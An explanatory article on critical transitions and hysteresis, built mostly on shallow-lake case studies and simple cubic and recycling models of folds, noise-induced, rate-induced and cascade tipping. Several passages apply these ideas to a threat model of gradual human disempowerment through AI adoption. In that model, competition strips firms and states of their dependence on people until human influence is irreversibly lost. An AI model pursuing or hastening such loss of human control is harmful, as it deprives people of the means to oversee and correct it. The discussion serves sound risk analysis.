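# Critical transitions and hysteresis in gradual societal change

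## How slow change could hide a sudden and lasting shift

A critical transition is an abrupt shift of a system from one lasting condition to another when a slowly changing outside pressure passes a threshold. It usually comes with hysteresis, which means that the system's condition depends on the path it took to get there, so removing the pressure may not restore the old condition. Both ideas come from the mathematics of dynamical systems. Ecologists began using them in the 1970s to explain why some lakes, reefs and woodlands changed character quickly after long periods in which only their surroundings had been changing. Researchers have since applied them to the climate, to economies and political systems, and more recently to the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) on society.

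### A lake that turned murky

Lake Veluwe is a large lake in the centre of the Netherlands, on average 1.5 metres deep. When land reclamation created it in 1957, the water was clear enough to see the bottom everywhere, even in summer. Meadows of stoneworts, which are algae that grow like rooted plants, covered the lake bed. Through the 1960s, sewage works and farmland streams carried more and more phosphorus into the lake, and by the early 1970s dense blooms of microscopic cyanobacteria had replaced the stoneworts. In 1979 water managers cut the phosphorus load from more than 3 grams per square metre a year to about 1, but the lake stayed murky. The decline had taken a few years, but Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues, in *Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes*, date the full recovery to 1996, 17 years after the cut.

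In a lake, water clarity can be treated as the state variable, the quantity to be explained. The driver is the inflow of phosphorus, an outside condition that changes slowly and affects the state variable. Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues (2001) report in *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems* that clarity in shallow lakes often hardly changes as nutrients build up, until they reach a critical level at which the lake goes from clear to turbid and most of the underwater plants disappear.

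The plants explain why the lake stays clear for so long and then turns murky quickly. Extra phosphorus feeds algae, but the plants take up nutrients, shelter the water fleas that graze on algae, and hold down the mud, so a little extra murk clears again. This is a damping feedback, in which a change causes a counteracting change. But the plants also need light. Once the water is murky enough to kill some of them, fewer are left to clear it, so it gets murkier and more plants die. This is a reinforcing feedback, in which a change causes more change in the same direction. The lake shifts from clear to murky when the reinforcing feedback becomes stronger than the damping one.

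A stable state is a condition to which a system returns after a small disturbance. Lenton, Abrams and colleagues (2023), in *Key concepts*, give the example of a person leaning back on a chair, who settles upright again after leaning a little but ends up on the floor, which is also a stable position, after leaning too far. These two positions are alternative stable states, meaning that the same system can persist in either one under the same value of the driver. A shallow lake with a moderate phosphorus level also has two stable states, one clear and full of plants and the other turbid and bare. A system's resilience is the largest disturbance it can absorb and still return to its original state. Adding phosphorus reduces the lake's resilience long before the water visibly changes. A tipping point is the threshold beyond which the system's own feedbacks carry it into a different state.

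Such shifts surprise people because someone who monitors only clarity sees almost no change while the lake is losing its capacity to recover. Scheffer and Carpenter (2003) point out that the shift need not have a large cause, though people naturally look for one, since a tiny further change in conditions is enough for a system already at its threshold. According to the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Insight #2 Regime shifts* (2016), the slow weakening of the feedbacks that hold a system in place usually goes unnoticed until the shift itself. At Lake Veluwe, however, the change was only partly hidden. Stonewort cover and water transparency had both declined in the last clear years, so someone counting plants would have had some notice.

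The stoneworts in Lake Veluwe vanished when phosphorus rose above 0.20 milligrams per litre and returned only when it fell below 0.10. The lower figure is the return threshold, the level to which the driver must fall before the earlier state returns. Between the two figures, the lake could be clear or murky depending on its history. A model with a single equation can produce such a gap. In Lake Veluwe, the gap was largely due to bream. The algae thinned out promptly after 1979, but bream feeding on the lake floor, helped by the wind, kept stirring up mud. Restoring the clear water therefore took more than lowering phosphorus. The plants spread into deeper water only after commercial fishing had cut the bream from about 120 to 40 kilograms per hectare. Zebra mussels then came back too and helped to filter the water.

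A single lake cannot establish a general rule, and Ibelings and colleagues grant that field data alone could not formally demonstrate cause and effect. An Australian working group reviewed 135 papers on freshwater ecosystems and found little empirical evidence of shifts between alternative stable states, except in some shallow lakes in temperate climates (Capon 2015). The sample even favoured such findings, because the group had chosen papers with terms for sudden change in their titles and keywords. Shallow lakes may be closer to the exception than the rule, so any claim that societies behave the same way needs evidence about societies.

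### Whether gradual change leaves time to correct course

Slow change usually looks safer than fast change because people can watch the harm build up and respond, but this assumes that harm grows and shrinks roughly in step with its cause. A town whose lake gets a little greener each year can argue about its sewage, build a treatment plant and see whether the water improves. If AI changes society gradually, people may likewise be able to notice lost jobs or weakened institutions and adjust. But if gradual change hides a threshold beyond which correction becomes much harder, societies may have less time to change course than they seem to.

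*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humans could lose their influence over the economy, culture and states through many small steps of AI adoption, without any sudden takeover. According to the paper, these systems serve people partly because they depend on people. Voting and consumer choice are visible ways of steering them, but the paper argues that their less visible dependence on human labour and thought probably matters more. Firms need workers, who then have wages to spend on what they want. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and that need has pushed many of them towards public schooling and wider political rights. A state funded by oil revenue instead can be less responsive to its citizens.

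AI could remove the need that firms and states have for people. A firm that insists on human decisions may lose to one that does not, and a state may likewise fall behind its rivals, so each has a reason to keep replacing people even if nobody wants the overall result. As firms and states depend less on people, they face less pressure to keep them prosperous and represented. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would be hard to stop because losses in one system spill over into the others. Companies that grow rich on automation can use the money to influence policy and public opinion, which makes political correction harder just when it is most useful. Economic growth might also hide the loss for a long time. Kulveit and colleagues expect the end result to be effectively irreversible.

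None of this establishes a threshold. Kulveit and colleagues list "thresholds or tipping points" beyond which human influence becomes critically compromised among the open research questions, and they do not locate one or show that one exists. For now the lake is an analogy. Showing that society can shift in the same way would require naming a state variable and a driver, and showing that the feedbacks between them are strong enough to produce two stable states. Listing reinforcing loops is not enough. Scheffer and colleagues make the same point about ecosystems, where a proven reinforcing feedback is compatible with anything from a smooth response to pronounced hysteresis, depending on its strength.

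### Slow, abrupt and hard to undo

Discussions of tipping points tend to treat three claims as one: that a change is slow, that it is abrupt at some point, and that it is hard to undo. Official definitions have helped to cause this confusion. In IPBES's *tipping point*, a glossary entry from the intergovernmental body that assesses biodiversity, one definition requires both rapid change and no return to the former state. The IPCC's *Annex I*, a glossary from the United Nations climate panel, likewise defines abrupt climate change as both fast and persistent. Disaster Risk Gateway's *Tipping Point* reproduces a looser and more useful IPCC definition, in which a system reorganises "often abruptly and/or irreversibly". Lenton and colleagues explicitly allow for tipping points that are neither abrupt nor irreversible.

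Slow change can stay gradual throughout, without hiding a sudden shift. According to Scheffer and colleagues, deeper lakes may respond smoothly to nutrients, with a single equilibrium for each nutrient level, so that lowering the level reverses the change along the same path. Even a heavily polluted lake does not necessarily shift suddenly. Lake Beauclair in Florida lies just downstream of Lake Apopka, which lost its underwater plants in the 1940s. In *Abrupt Biological Response to Hydrologic and Land-use Changes in Lake Apopka*, Schelske, Lowe and colleagues took sediment cores from both lakes and found that the phosphorus reaching Beauclair had been rising since the nineteenth century, apparently without the rapid shift seen in the Apopka core.

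Abrupt change can be easy to undo. Lake Veluwe lost its transparency again in 2002, during large-scale dredging and record rainfall, but was clear from 2003, after the dredging ended. A slow driver can also produce a reversible jump. Some ecosystems barely respond over a wide range of conditions and then respond steeply near a critical level, yet have only one equilibrium under any given conditions, so easing the pressure a little brings them back up the same slope. While the pressure is rising, this looks much like a critical transition. Scheffer and colleagues therefore do not accept a large observed shift as proof of alternative stable states, and the same caution applies to a sudden fall in employment or in trust in government.

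Whether a change is "abrupt" also depends on what it is compared with. Lenton and colleagues define it as fast relative to the driver, so an abrupt change may still be very slow in absolute terms. Around 5,000 years ago, much of the Sahara went from vegetation and lakes to desert while summer sunlight was declining gradually over thousands of years. Geologists can reasonably call that shift abrupt, even if the people living through it would not have.

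Change can also be hard to undo without ever being abrupt. As the Greenland ice sheet melts, its surface sinks into warmer air and melts faster, and past a certain point the loss sustains itself. If the ice sheet disappeared, it would regrow only in a climate colder than the preindustrial one. But an ice sheet of that size takes many centuries to melt. People living before and after the tipping point would both see it shrinking slowly, and they could not tell from the slow pace whether the point had been passed.

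Such delays can help as well as mislead. According to a James Cook University media release on work by the reef ecologist Terry Hughes and colleagues, a slow response may give people time to steer a system back to a safer state after it has crossed a threshold. People can use that time only if they know they have it, and Hughes thinks the harder task is persuading enough of them to abandon business as usual before it runs out.

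The history of Lake Apopka shows why it can matter to keep the claims separate. In the popular account, a hurricane in 1947 tore up the plants and the lake turned murky within weeks. Scheffer and colleagues used it as an example of a shock tipping a weakened lake. Schelske, Lowe and colleagues (2010) disputed this account in *How anthropogenic darkening of Lake Apopka induced benthic light limitation*. The hurricane had passed more than 250 kilometres away, closer storms in 1944 and 1945 had no comparable effect, and aerial photographs showed an extensive algal bloom six months before the storm. They attribute the change to the draining of lakeside wetlands for farming, which sent dark, nutrient-rich water into the lake and raised its level, and they estimate that the lake-wide shift took at least several years.

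So the change was much less dramatic than it first appeared, but it was no easier to undo. According to the St. Johns River Water Management District's *Connected by Water*, Florida's legislature ordered a restoration effort in 1985, and the district bought out farms on the north shore in 1996 to cut the phosphorus. Coveney (2016) reports that by 2012 native underwater plants covered about 23 of the lake's roughly 12,500 hectares. This slow recovery is weaker evidence of hysteresis than the two thresholds at Lake Veluwe, because droughts also killed much of the regrowth, but it still shows that a change can be hard to reverse even if it was not sudden.

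Kulveit and colleagues describe gradual disempowerment as a series of small steps with an effectively irreversible outcome, and their argument doesn't require a sudden jump. One simplified model in their paper does have something like a jump, with wages growing for a while as AI takes over tasks, then collapsing before automation is complete. Whether wages would recover if automation were scaled back is a separate question. They also discuss Atoosa Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" hypothesis, in which AI-driven damage builds up slowly until a triggering event brings irreversible collapse. That collapse would be an unmistakable warning, though perhaps too late to be useful. A loss of influence that was slow throughout and still irreversible might give no such warning, and people could go on believing they had time to correct it well after they had lost the means.

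## Alternative stable states and hysteresis

The comparison between lakes and societies depends on the idea of alternative stable states. Ecologists treated this idea mathematically before they had good field evidence for it. Beisner (2003) traces it to Richard Lewontin, who argued in 1969 that a community of species may have several stable points if the equations describing it are nonlinear, meaning that effects are not proportional to causes.

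Holling (1973), in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, supplied field examples and much of the vocabulary. He distinguished resilience from stability, which he defined as the ability to return quickly to equilibrium. One of his examples is the spruce budworm, an insect of eastern Canadian forests that is very rare for decades, then multiplies until it destroys most of the mature fir. Holling considered this forest community highly unstable and, for that reason, enormously resilient, because each outbreak makes way for the young trees that feed later generations of budworm.

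Lewontin was thinking of a constant environment in which a disturbance moves the community from one state to another. Beisner traces a second approach to a 1977 paper by Robert May, in which the environment changes and can remove the state the community is in. This second approach is the relevant one for gradual change, and Scheffer and colleagues applied it in 2001 to lakes, coral reefs, woodlands, deserts and oceans. By then the field had reason to be careful, because critics had strongly attacked the first experimental examples. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, write that catastrophe theory, a related branch of mathematics that René Thom developed and Christopher Zeeman popularised, fell into disuse after severe criticism of its methods.

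### Why a shallow lake can have two thresholds

In a shallow lake, plants keep the water clear, but they die if it becomes too murky. Scheffer and colleagues capture this feedback in a simple model with three assumptions: murkiness rises with the nutrient level, plants reduce murkiness at any nutrient level, and the plants disappear once murkiness passes a critical value.

A example with invented numbers shows how two thresholds follow. Suppose that murkiness equals the nutrient level in a lake without plants, that plants halve it, and that they die when murkiness exceeds 10. A planted lake with a nutrient level of 8 has a murkiness of 4. If nutrients rise to 18, murkiness rises to 9 and the plants survive. Just above 20, murkiness passes 10 and the plants die, which doubles murkiness to about 20. Cutting nutrients back to 18 doesn't bring the plants back, because a bare lake at that level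 has a murkiness of 18. They can return only when nutrients fall below 10.

Between 10 and 20, the lake can be in either state, and each state maintains itself. The ratio of the two thresholds equals the factor by which plants clear the water, so if plants did not affect clarity, there would be only one threshold. Lake Veluwe's two phosphorus thresholds happen to have the same ratio.

Fish widen the gap by stirring up mud, as the bream did in Lake Veluwe, and by eating water fleas, which feed on algae. In a lake without plants, water fleas have nowhere to hide, so fish eat most of them and more algae survive. In real lakes, vegetation may die back gradually instead of vanishing at a single critical murkiness as it does in the model, because plants in shallow water get enough light for longer than plants in deep water.

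### A model with two folds

One of the simplest equations with this behaviour is

dx/dt = h + x − x³

Here x is the state variable, h is the driver, and dx/dt is the rate at which x changes. For a lake, x could be murkiness relative to a midpoint, and h could be the nutrient supply. Negative values of x would then mean clear water and positive values murky water. The term x is a reinforcing feedback because it pushes the system further from zero in whichever direction it has already moved. The term −x³ is a damping feedback that is weaker than the reinforcing one near zero but stronger further out. The units are arbitrary, and the equation does not describe any particular lake.

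The system rests wherever dx/dt is zero. When h is 0, this happens at x = −1, 0 and 1. If something moves x from −1 to −0.9, then dx/dt is −0.9 + 0.729, or −0.171, so x falls back to −1. If something moves x from 0 to 0.1, dx/dt is positive and x keeps rising until it reaches 1. So −1 and 1 are stable states, and 0 is an unstable state that separates them.

For other values of h, the resting states are the solutions of h = x³ − x. As h rises, the lower stable state and the unstable state move towards each other. They meet at the local peak of the curve x³ − x, where its slope, 3x² − 1, is zero. This happens at x = −0.577 and h = 0.385. As h falls, the upper stable state meets the unstable state in the same way, at x = 0.577 and h = −0.385. These two values of h are folds, or saddle-node bifurcations, which are driver values at which a stable state meets an unstable one and both disappear.

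| Driver h | Lower stable state | Unstable state | Upper stable state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.1 | −0.946 | −0.101 | 1.047 |
| 0.2 | −0.879 | −0.209 | 1.088 |
| 0.3 | −0.786 | −0.339 | 1.125 |
| 0.385 (fold) | −0.577 | −0.577 | 1.155 |

Suppose x starts at −1 and h rises slowly from 0. As h approaches 0.385, x rises gradually to −0.577. Beyond this fold, the lower state no longer exists, so x jumps to about +1.155. During the first three quarters of h's rise to the fold, x covers only about 9 per cent of the total distance it travels, and by the fold it has covered about 20 per cent. It covers the other 80 per cent in the jump, with almost no further increase in h.

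Suppose someone notices the jump and brings h back to its starting value of 0. The state moves from 1.155 to 1, which recovers only about 7 per cent of the distance. To restore the lower state, h has to fall below −0.385, where x drops from +0.577 to about −1.155.

The cubic equation has two folds because of the way it is built. In another equation from Scheffer and colleagues, the existence of folds depends on the strength of one feedback. With one choice of settings it reads

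dx/dt = a − bx + rx²/(1 + x²)

For a lake, x is the amount of nutrients held in algae, a is the inflow of nutrients, b is the rate at which the lake loses them, and r is the strength of recycling inside the lake. Recycling increases steeply as x approaches 1. Two stable states can exist only if, at some values of x, recycling rises faster with x than losses do. In this version of the equation, this requires r to be more than about 1.54 times b.

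With b fixed at 1, a lake with r = 1.5 responds smoothly to nutrients, even though recycling is a reinforcing feedback. If r is 1.8, the lake turns murky when the inflow passes about 0.15 and clears when it falls below about 0.09. If r is 2.5, the lake turns murky at about 0.10 and stays murky even when the inflow is zero, so no cut in pollution can restore it. A moderate difference in the strength of one feedback can therefore determine whether a lake responds smoothly or cannot recover, and an observer who saw only the early years would have trouble telling the two lakes apart.

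### The ball in the valley

Ecologists often picture such a system as a ball on a hilly surface. The ball's position is the system's state, valleys are stable states, and the hilltop between two valleys is the unstable state. For the cubic model, the height of the surface is x⁴/4 − x²/2 − hx. When h = 0, the surface has two equally deep valleys, at x = −1 and x = 1, and the hill between them rises 0.25 units above them.

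Raising h tilts the surface. At h = 0.3, 78 per cent of the way to the fold, the ball has moved only from −1 to −0.786, a tenth of the distance it will eventually move. But it has already lost most of its protection, because the hill in front of it is now about 0.025 units high, a tenth of its original height, and the distance from the ball to the hilltop, the model's measure of resilience, has fallen from 1 to about 0.45.

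Beisner points out that a ball can change valleys if something pushes it over the hill or if the surface changes until its valley disappears. Often the two combine. According to Holling, the catch of lake trout in Lake Michigan fluctuated around six million pounds a year from 1898 to 1940, rose for four years, and then collapsed almost to nothing by the 1950s. The trigger was probably the sea lamprey, a parasitic fish that had spread through a new canal, although there were still very few lampreys at the time. Holling argues that heavy fishing had already reduced the trout population's resilience, and that without the lamprey, some other unexpected event would have had the same effect.

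The valley's width represents resilience. Its steepness determines how quickly the ball rolls back after a small push, and some ecologists call this speed of return "engineering resilience". Near a fold, the valley becomes shallower and narrower, so recovery slows. Researchers have tried to use this slowing as a warning of an approaching transition.

The picture also requires separating state variables (the ball) from drivers (the surface). A driver has to be largely independent of the state it affects. In Beisner's example, fishing is a driver if the catch rate does not depend on how many fish are left, but a state variable if boats quickly go elsewhere when catches fall. The benefit of using AI is similarly hard to classify, because it may grow as more people use AI.

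### How hysteresis differs from similar patterns

A system shows hysteresis if, at some value of the driver, the state it settles into depends on whether the driver rose or fell to that value, however slowly it moved. The last condition excludes simple lag. A heavy iron pan on a low flame is cooler if the cook has just turned the flame up to that level than if he has just turned it down, but the difference disappears if he waits. In the cubic model at h = 0, the difference between the states −1 and +1 never disappears. People can undo a shift of this kind by moving the driver past the return threshold or, if the old valley still exists, by pushing the state itself back over the hill.

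Alternative stable states can exist without any visible hysteresis. Beisner notes that an equilibrium may return along exactly the path it left by. In the cubic model, raising the driver h from 0 to 0.3 and lowering it again takes x from −1 to −0.786 and back to −1. A second stable state existed the whole time, but the experiment didn't reveal it because h never reached the fold. A society that has reversed many small changes without trouble could also have an alternative stable state that those changes were too small to reveal.

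A system can recover slowly without having a second stable state. Holling describes lakes that had received sewage for years and improved only gradually once it went elsewhere, because nutrients stored in the mud slowed their recovery. In such cases the remedy is to reduce the pressure and wait. Slow recovery is hard to tell apart from hysteresis in practice, since a lake that is still murky after ten years may be in a second stable state or may still be recovering. The stored nutrients also mean that the driver may not have returned to its old value. Managers may have cut the inflow by two thirds while the nutrient concentration in the water, which the algae respond to, has hardly changed.

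Path dependence is a broader idea than hysteresis and means only that history affects the outcome. For example, when two species compete more strongly with each other than with their own kind, whichever starts out more numerous can drive out the other. The result depends on history even if no driver has ever changed. Undoing it means removing many of the winners or bringing back enough of the losers, and there may be no return threshold at which a change in conditions alone would reverse the outcome.

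The economist W. Brian Arthur described a special case, lock-in through increasing returns, in a 1989 paper on competing technologies. In Arthur's model, buyers arrive in random order, some prefer technology A and some prefer B, and both technologies become more useful as more people adopt them. Suppose some buyers value A 10 points more than B, and each earlier adopter adds one point to a technology's value. Once B is more than 10 adopters ahead, even those buyers choose B, so every later buyer does too.

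Breaking the lock-in requires subsidizing A, making the two technologies compatible, or getting users to agree to switch together. The subsidy needed grows with delay, as B's lead widens. When B is 50 adopters ahead, a buyer who prefers A needs a subsidy of more than 40 points to choose it, and when B is 100 ahead, more than 90. In the cubic model, by contrast, the return threshold stays at −0.385 however long people wait.

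A ratchet moves in only one direction and stays wherever it stops. Under Britain's triple lock policy, the state pension rises each year by the highest of price inflation, wage growth and 2.5 per cent. High inflation pushes the pension up, but low inflation afterwards does not bring it back down. This system has neither two alternative stable states nor reinforcing feedback, so the change cannot be reversed however much the pressure weakens. Changing the rule that blocks downward movement would reverse it.

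Change is irreversible with respect to a driver when no possible value of that driver restores the old state. The lake with strong recycling is an example, although its managers can still weaken the recycling, for example by dredging the mud. Cloud forests are harder to restore. Scheffer and colleagues explain that their trees draw water from passing clouds, so felling them can leave the ground too dry for the forest to grow back. Someone would have to supply water until new trees could collect their own. Extinction is the strictest case, because the species needed for recovery no longer exists.

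These differences affect how a gradual change can be corrected. Waiting is enough once a slow recovery has begun, but it makes lock-in harder to break and does not reverse a ratchet. Economists discussing lasting unemployment add to the confusion by using "hysteresis" for several of these patterns.

### What would show that a system has two stable states

The most direct test for alternative stable states is to start similar systems in different states under the same conditions and see whether they stay different. Another is to slowly raise and then lower the driver and see whether the state shifts at different values. Beisner adds that once an experimenter has pushed a system into a new state, it must stay there without further pushing. Scheffer and colleagues find the strongest cases where several kinds of evidence agree: repeated shifts, known feedbacks that maintain each state, and models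 in which those feedbacks are strong enough to explain the field data. Statistical analysis of a noisy record is much weaker evidence than these.

Walker and Meyers (2004) built a database of ecological thresholds largely to distinguish systems with several attractors (the states or patterns towards which a system moves) from systems that change abruptly but have only one. They consider the distinction important because it can greatly affect how a system should be managed. If a system has only one attractor, easing the pressure is enough to reverse the change.

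Historical events sometimes come close to the first test. In parts of Botswana and Tanzania, a cattle plague and elephant hunting sharply reduced the number of grazing animals from the 1890s, and for a few decades tree seedlings survived. Scheffer and colleagues report that grazers, which had kept the land open while it was grass, could not clear the trees once they were grown. This is what we would expect if grassland and woodland were both stable states.

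Fisheries give weaker evidence. Before 1930, Great Lakes fleets took large catches of lake sturgeon, lake herring and whitefish for a long period, and then each stock collapsed. Holling reports that none showed any sign of returning to earlier numbers after fishing eased. Sturgeon grow and mature slowly, so they may simply have needed more time. Herring breed faster, and their decline in the early 1920s came before the worst deterioration of the water, so a second stable state is more plausible for them. But there was no control, and Holling admits that such a selection of examples is inevitably biased and that some badly disturbed systems have recovered fully.

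Lake restoration comes closer to an experiment, because managers can remove fish once and leave the nutrient supply alone. If the lake has two stable states, the water should clear and stay clear, because the plants that grow back will keep it that way. Scheffer (2001) writes in *Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes* that a temporary cut in the fish stock can often switch a murky lake to a stable clear state. Scheffer and colleagues add that the nutrient level must not be too high. In the invented example above, fish removal could work at a nutrient level of 15, where both states exist, but its effect would not last at 25, where only the murky state exists.

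In *Lake restoration: successes, failures and long-term effects* (2007), Martin Søndergaard and colleagues reviewed more than 70 projects, mainly in shallow lakes in Denmark and the Netherlands. In more than half of the projects that removed fish, the water became much clearer within a few years. Only a few lakes had long records, but most of those were murky again within ten years. Likely reasons include phosphorus released from the mud, too small a cut in the phosphorus flowing in, and plants that never became established.

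These relapses fit the two-state theory if the lakes still held too many nutrients for a clear state to exist, but they fit equally well with lakes that have only one state, where removing fish is a temporary disturbance. The lakes that stayed clear are better evidence for two states, provided that nobody kept removing fish or reduced the nutrients at the same time. Lake Veluwe does not meet this condition because phosphorus and bream both fell there.

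Restoration can be easier when timed for periods when the barrier between stable states is low. In a University of Wisconsin–Madison news article about the 2001 review, Scheffer said that the researchers were exploring whether El Niño episodes could provide such periods in degraded dry lands. In the drier parts of central Chile, shrubby woodland may be able to return only in rare wet years when there are few plant-eating animals.

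Wider surveys show that shallow lakes are a contested case too. A 2005 review by Arne Schröder and colleagues found 35 direct experiments on alternative stable states in various ecosystems and accepted 21 as valid tests. About 62 per cent of those 21 found alternative stable states. That is a respectable share, but researchers tend to run such experiments where they expect two states. In 2023, Thomas Davidson and colleagues reported that alternative equilibria did not help explain long-term patterns in the amount of algae in shallow lakes, where the theory had seemed most secure.

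### How often thresholds appear in field data

Hillebrand and colleagues (2020) looked for thresholds in 36 sets of results from published meta-analyses, which pool the findings of many studies. The data, collected for other purposes, included 4,601 measurements from field experiments and observational studies of how ecosystems had responded to pressures such as fertiliser, warming, fishing and habitat loss. If thresholds are common, stronger pressure should at some point produce a new kind of response.

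The team tested each set for three things. The first was a change in responses with pressure, which appeared in 23 of the 36 sets. The second was a change in how widely the responses varied, which would be expected if some systems had crossed a threshold and others had not. Eight sets showed such a change, but only three were consistent with a new type of response emerging above a threshold: the effects of land use on mammals, of warming on corals, and of fertiliser on the respiration of soil microbes. The third was a split of responses into two separate clusters, as two stable states would produce, and no set showed one. Responses mostly grew larger and more varied as the pressure increased.

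The absence of thresholds in these data is weaker evidence against them than it may look. When Hillebrand's team simulated data with thresholds built in, random variation soon hid them, and the test for two clusters was the first to fail. The paper is somewhat inconsistent about how much variation is too much. Its summary refers to minor variation, but its methods section reports that two of the three tests remained reliable as long as the noise was less than about half the size of the signal. However, one of those two tests detects any change with pressure, so it cannot distinguish a threshold from a smooth trend.

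The data were also unsuited to finding hysteresis. Each measurement compared a disturbed site or plot with an undisturbed one, so the data did not show how the disturbed one changed as the pressure eased. Few of the experiments lasted longer than some tens of generations of the organisms involved.

In a response, Lade (2021) argued that pooling the data had hidden the thresholds. If ten lakes each turn murky suddenly but at ten different nutrient levels, their average murkiness rises in small steps that look like a gradual response. Lade pointed to extensive evidence from individual ecosystems, which a pooled analysis cannot overturn. Lade also defended thresholds as a practical guide. In behavioural experiments, people sharing a resource avoided a threshold merely because they knew it existed.

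Hillebrand (2021) accepted that thresholds exist, but replied that a list of positive cases cannot show how common thresholds are. A study that looks for a threshold and finds none is hard to publish, so nobody knows whether the known cases are a small fraction of those that exist or all of them. In the behavioural experiments, participants knew about the threshold in advance, which managers of real ecosystems rarely do.

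Hillebrand is more convincing than Lade about how often sudden shifts occur, because Lade's examples come from a literature biased towards positive results. Lade is right, however, that an average over thousands of measurements cannot rule out a fold in one particular lake, and the same would be true of one particular economy. But a general presumption that slow pressure leads to a sudden shift has little support even in ecology.

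Hillebrand also worries that people will treat thresholds as targets rather than warnings. Officials setting fishing quotas tend to choose the upper end of the range that scientists recommend, and farmers often use pesticides at the highest permitted dose. People watching for sudden collapse can also miss slow damage. In the pooled data, some ecosystems changed more than fivefold under even the weakest pressures, so staying below a supposed threshold would not have protected them.

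## Abrupt shifts caused by noise, speed or cascades, and thresholds crossed without harm

A system can shift abruptly while its driver is still below a fold, and a driver can pass a fold without causing a shift. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) divides tipping into three types by cause. Bifurcation-induced tipping happens when a driver passes a fold or a similar threshold and the system's state disappears or becomes unstable. Noise-induced tipping happens when random disturbances push a system out of a state that still exists. Rate-induced tipping happens when the state still exists but moves too fast for the system to keep up.

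Ashwin and colleagues demonstrate all three kinds of tipping in a climate model whose only variable is the ocean's average surface temperature. Ice reflects sunlight, so cooling produces more ice and then more cooling. The model has a stable warm state and a colder unstable state, and the planet freezes over if the temperature drops below the unstable state. To produce tipping at a fold, they dimmed the sunlight by 0.04 per cent a year until the warm state met the unstable one and disappeared.

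### Noise-induced tipping

In the picture of a ball in a valley, noise keeps shaking the ball while the landscape stays the same. The ball usually rolls back, but a run of pushes in one direction can eventually carry it over the hill. In the climate model, this can freeze the planet even under constant sunlight. Ashwin and colleagues cite Alfonso Sutera, who calculated that noise would move such a model between warm and cold climates about once every 100,000 years. That agrees well with the average interval in the geological record, but it does not explain why the real transitions were fairly regularly spaced.

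By a standard formula named after the physicist Hendrik Kramers, the average wait before noise pushes the ball over the hill grows exponentially with the hill's height. In the cubic model, dx/dt = h + x − x³, suppose noise typically moves x by about 0.07 around its resting state of −1. The average wait is then about 300 billion units of time when the driver h is 0. It falls to about 20,000 units at h = 0.2 and to about 100 at h = 0.3, before h reaches the fold at 0.385.

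Dakos, Boulton and colleagues (2024), in *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems*, consider it common in practice for noise to push a system out of its current state as conditions drift towards a fold but before they reach it. A manager who sets the limit at the fold therefore sets it too high. The safe level of the driver depends on how noisy the system is and how long it has to stay in its current state.

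The new state persists because it is also stable. At h = 0.3, the hill is about 24 times as high when measured from the new state as from the old one, so noise that carries the system across in 100 units of time would practically never bring it back.

### Rate-induced tipping

Rate-induced tipping is like dragging a landscape sideways under a ball resting in a valley. If the landscape moves slowly, the ball stays near the bottom of the valley. If it moves fast enough, the hill passes under the ball and leaves it on the far side. *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping* (2015) explains that, unlike in a fold, a stable state exists at every moment, and the speed at which it shifts determines whether the system tips.

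In the climate model, Ashwin and colleagues changed how the planet's reflectivity depends on temperature without bringing the warm state closer to disappearing. The change moved the warm state from about 18°C to 30°C and the unstable state from about 8°C to 20°C. A temperature of 18°C was safe before the change but too low afterwards, so the planet had to warm during the change. When the middle 80 per cent of the change took about 24 years, the temperature caught up. When it took about 23 years, the temperature collapsed, even though the warm state had become hotter.

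Ritchie, Alkhayuon and colleagues (2023) give a simple test for vulnerability in *Rate-induced tipping in natural and human systems*. A fast enough change can tip a system if the hilltop's new position lies beyond the valley's old position, as 20°C lies beyond 18°C. The cubic model is not vulnerable because its lower stable state always lies below −0.577 and its hilltop always lies above that value. Even a sudden change in h cannot leave the ball on the wrong side of the hilltop if the change stops short of the fold.

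A rough rule for the critical speed follows from how far the ball lags behind. In a steadily moving valley, the lag is roughly the valley's speed divided by the rate at which the ball recovers from small pushes. Tipping should begin when the lag reaches the distance to the hilltop. Ashwin and colleagues compare this rule with an equation they can solve exactly, which with one choice of settings reads

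dx/dt = (x + λ)² − 1

Here the driver λ rises at a constant speed r. The stable state is at x = −λ − 1 and the unstable state is at x = −λ + 1, so they stay 2 apart as λ rises. The recovery rate is also 2, and the rough rule gives a critical speed of 4.

For the exact answer, let y = x + λ, the system's position relative to the moving landscape. Then dy/dt = y² − 1 + r. This equation has resting points, at y = ±√(1 − r), only if r is no more than 1, so the true critical speed is 1, a quarter of the estimate. The rule's estimate is too high because it treats the pull back into the valley as growing steadily with distance, but the pull is strongest halfway to the hilltop and weakens beyond that.

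Some systems can tip this way without having a second stable state. In the "compost-bomb" instability, peaty soil overheats if the air warms too quickly, because warmth speeds up decay and decay releases heat. Ashwin and colleagues analyse a simplified system of this kind with only one stable state for each fixed value of the driver. The system moves away from that state abruptly, but once the driver stops changing it can only return there, so there is no hysteresis.

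Social examples are still tentative. *Rate-induced tipping in a solvable model with the Allee effect* (Yoshioka, 2026) models a population that grows above a minimum size and dies out below it. In one simulation, the minimum rises quickly from 10 to 90 per cent of the largest size the population can reach. A population that starts at 40 per cent dies out, but with a slower rise it would have had time to grow and stay above the minimum. The same equation reproduces the rise and fall in membership of Japan's inland fishing cooperatives between 1963 and 2023. However, many other equations could reproduce a single rise and fall, and Yoshioka presents the fit only as a proof of concept.

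In their 2023 review, Ritchie and colleagues describe speed as arguably even more relevant than critical levels today, because people are changing the climate, ecosystems and economies so fast. Their three main examples are models of a predator and its prey, an ocean circulation and a power grid. These show that the mechanism is possible in quite different systems, but not how often it operates in real ones.

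### Cascades

One system's state can be another system's driver, so a shift in the first may tip the second. Researchers call this a cascade and describe the driving system as upstream and the driven one as downstream.

In *The role of coupling and timescales for interacting tipping elements*, Ritchie, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025) study cascades using two cubic equations similar to the one above, each with a fold at a driver value of 2. The upstream driver rises slowly from 0 to 4. In one version, the downstream driver equals a coupling strength b times the distance the upstream state has moved. With their settings, the upstream state moves 0.73 before it reaches its fold and 3.93 in all.

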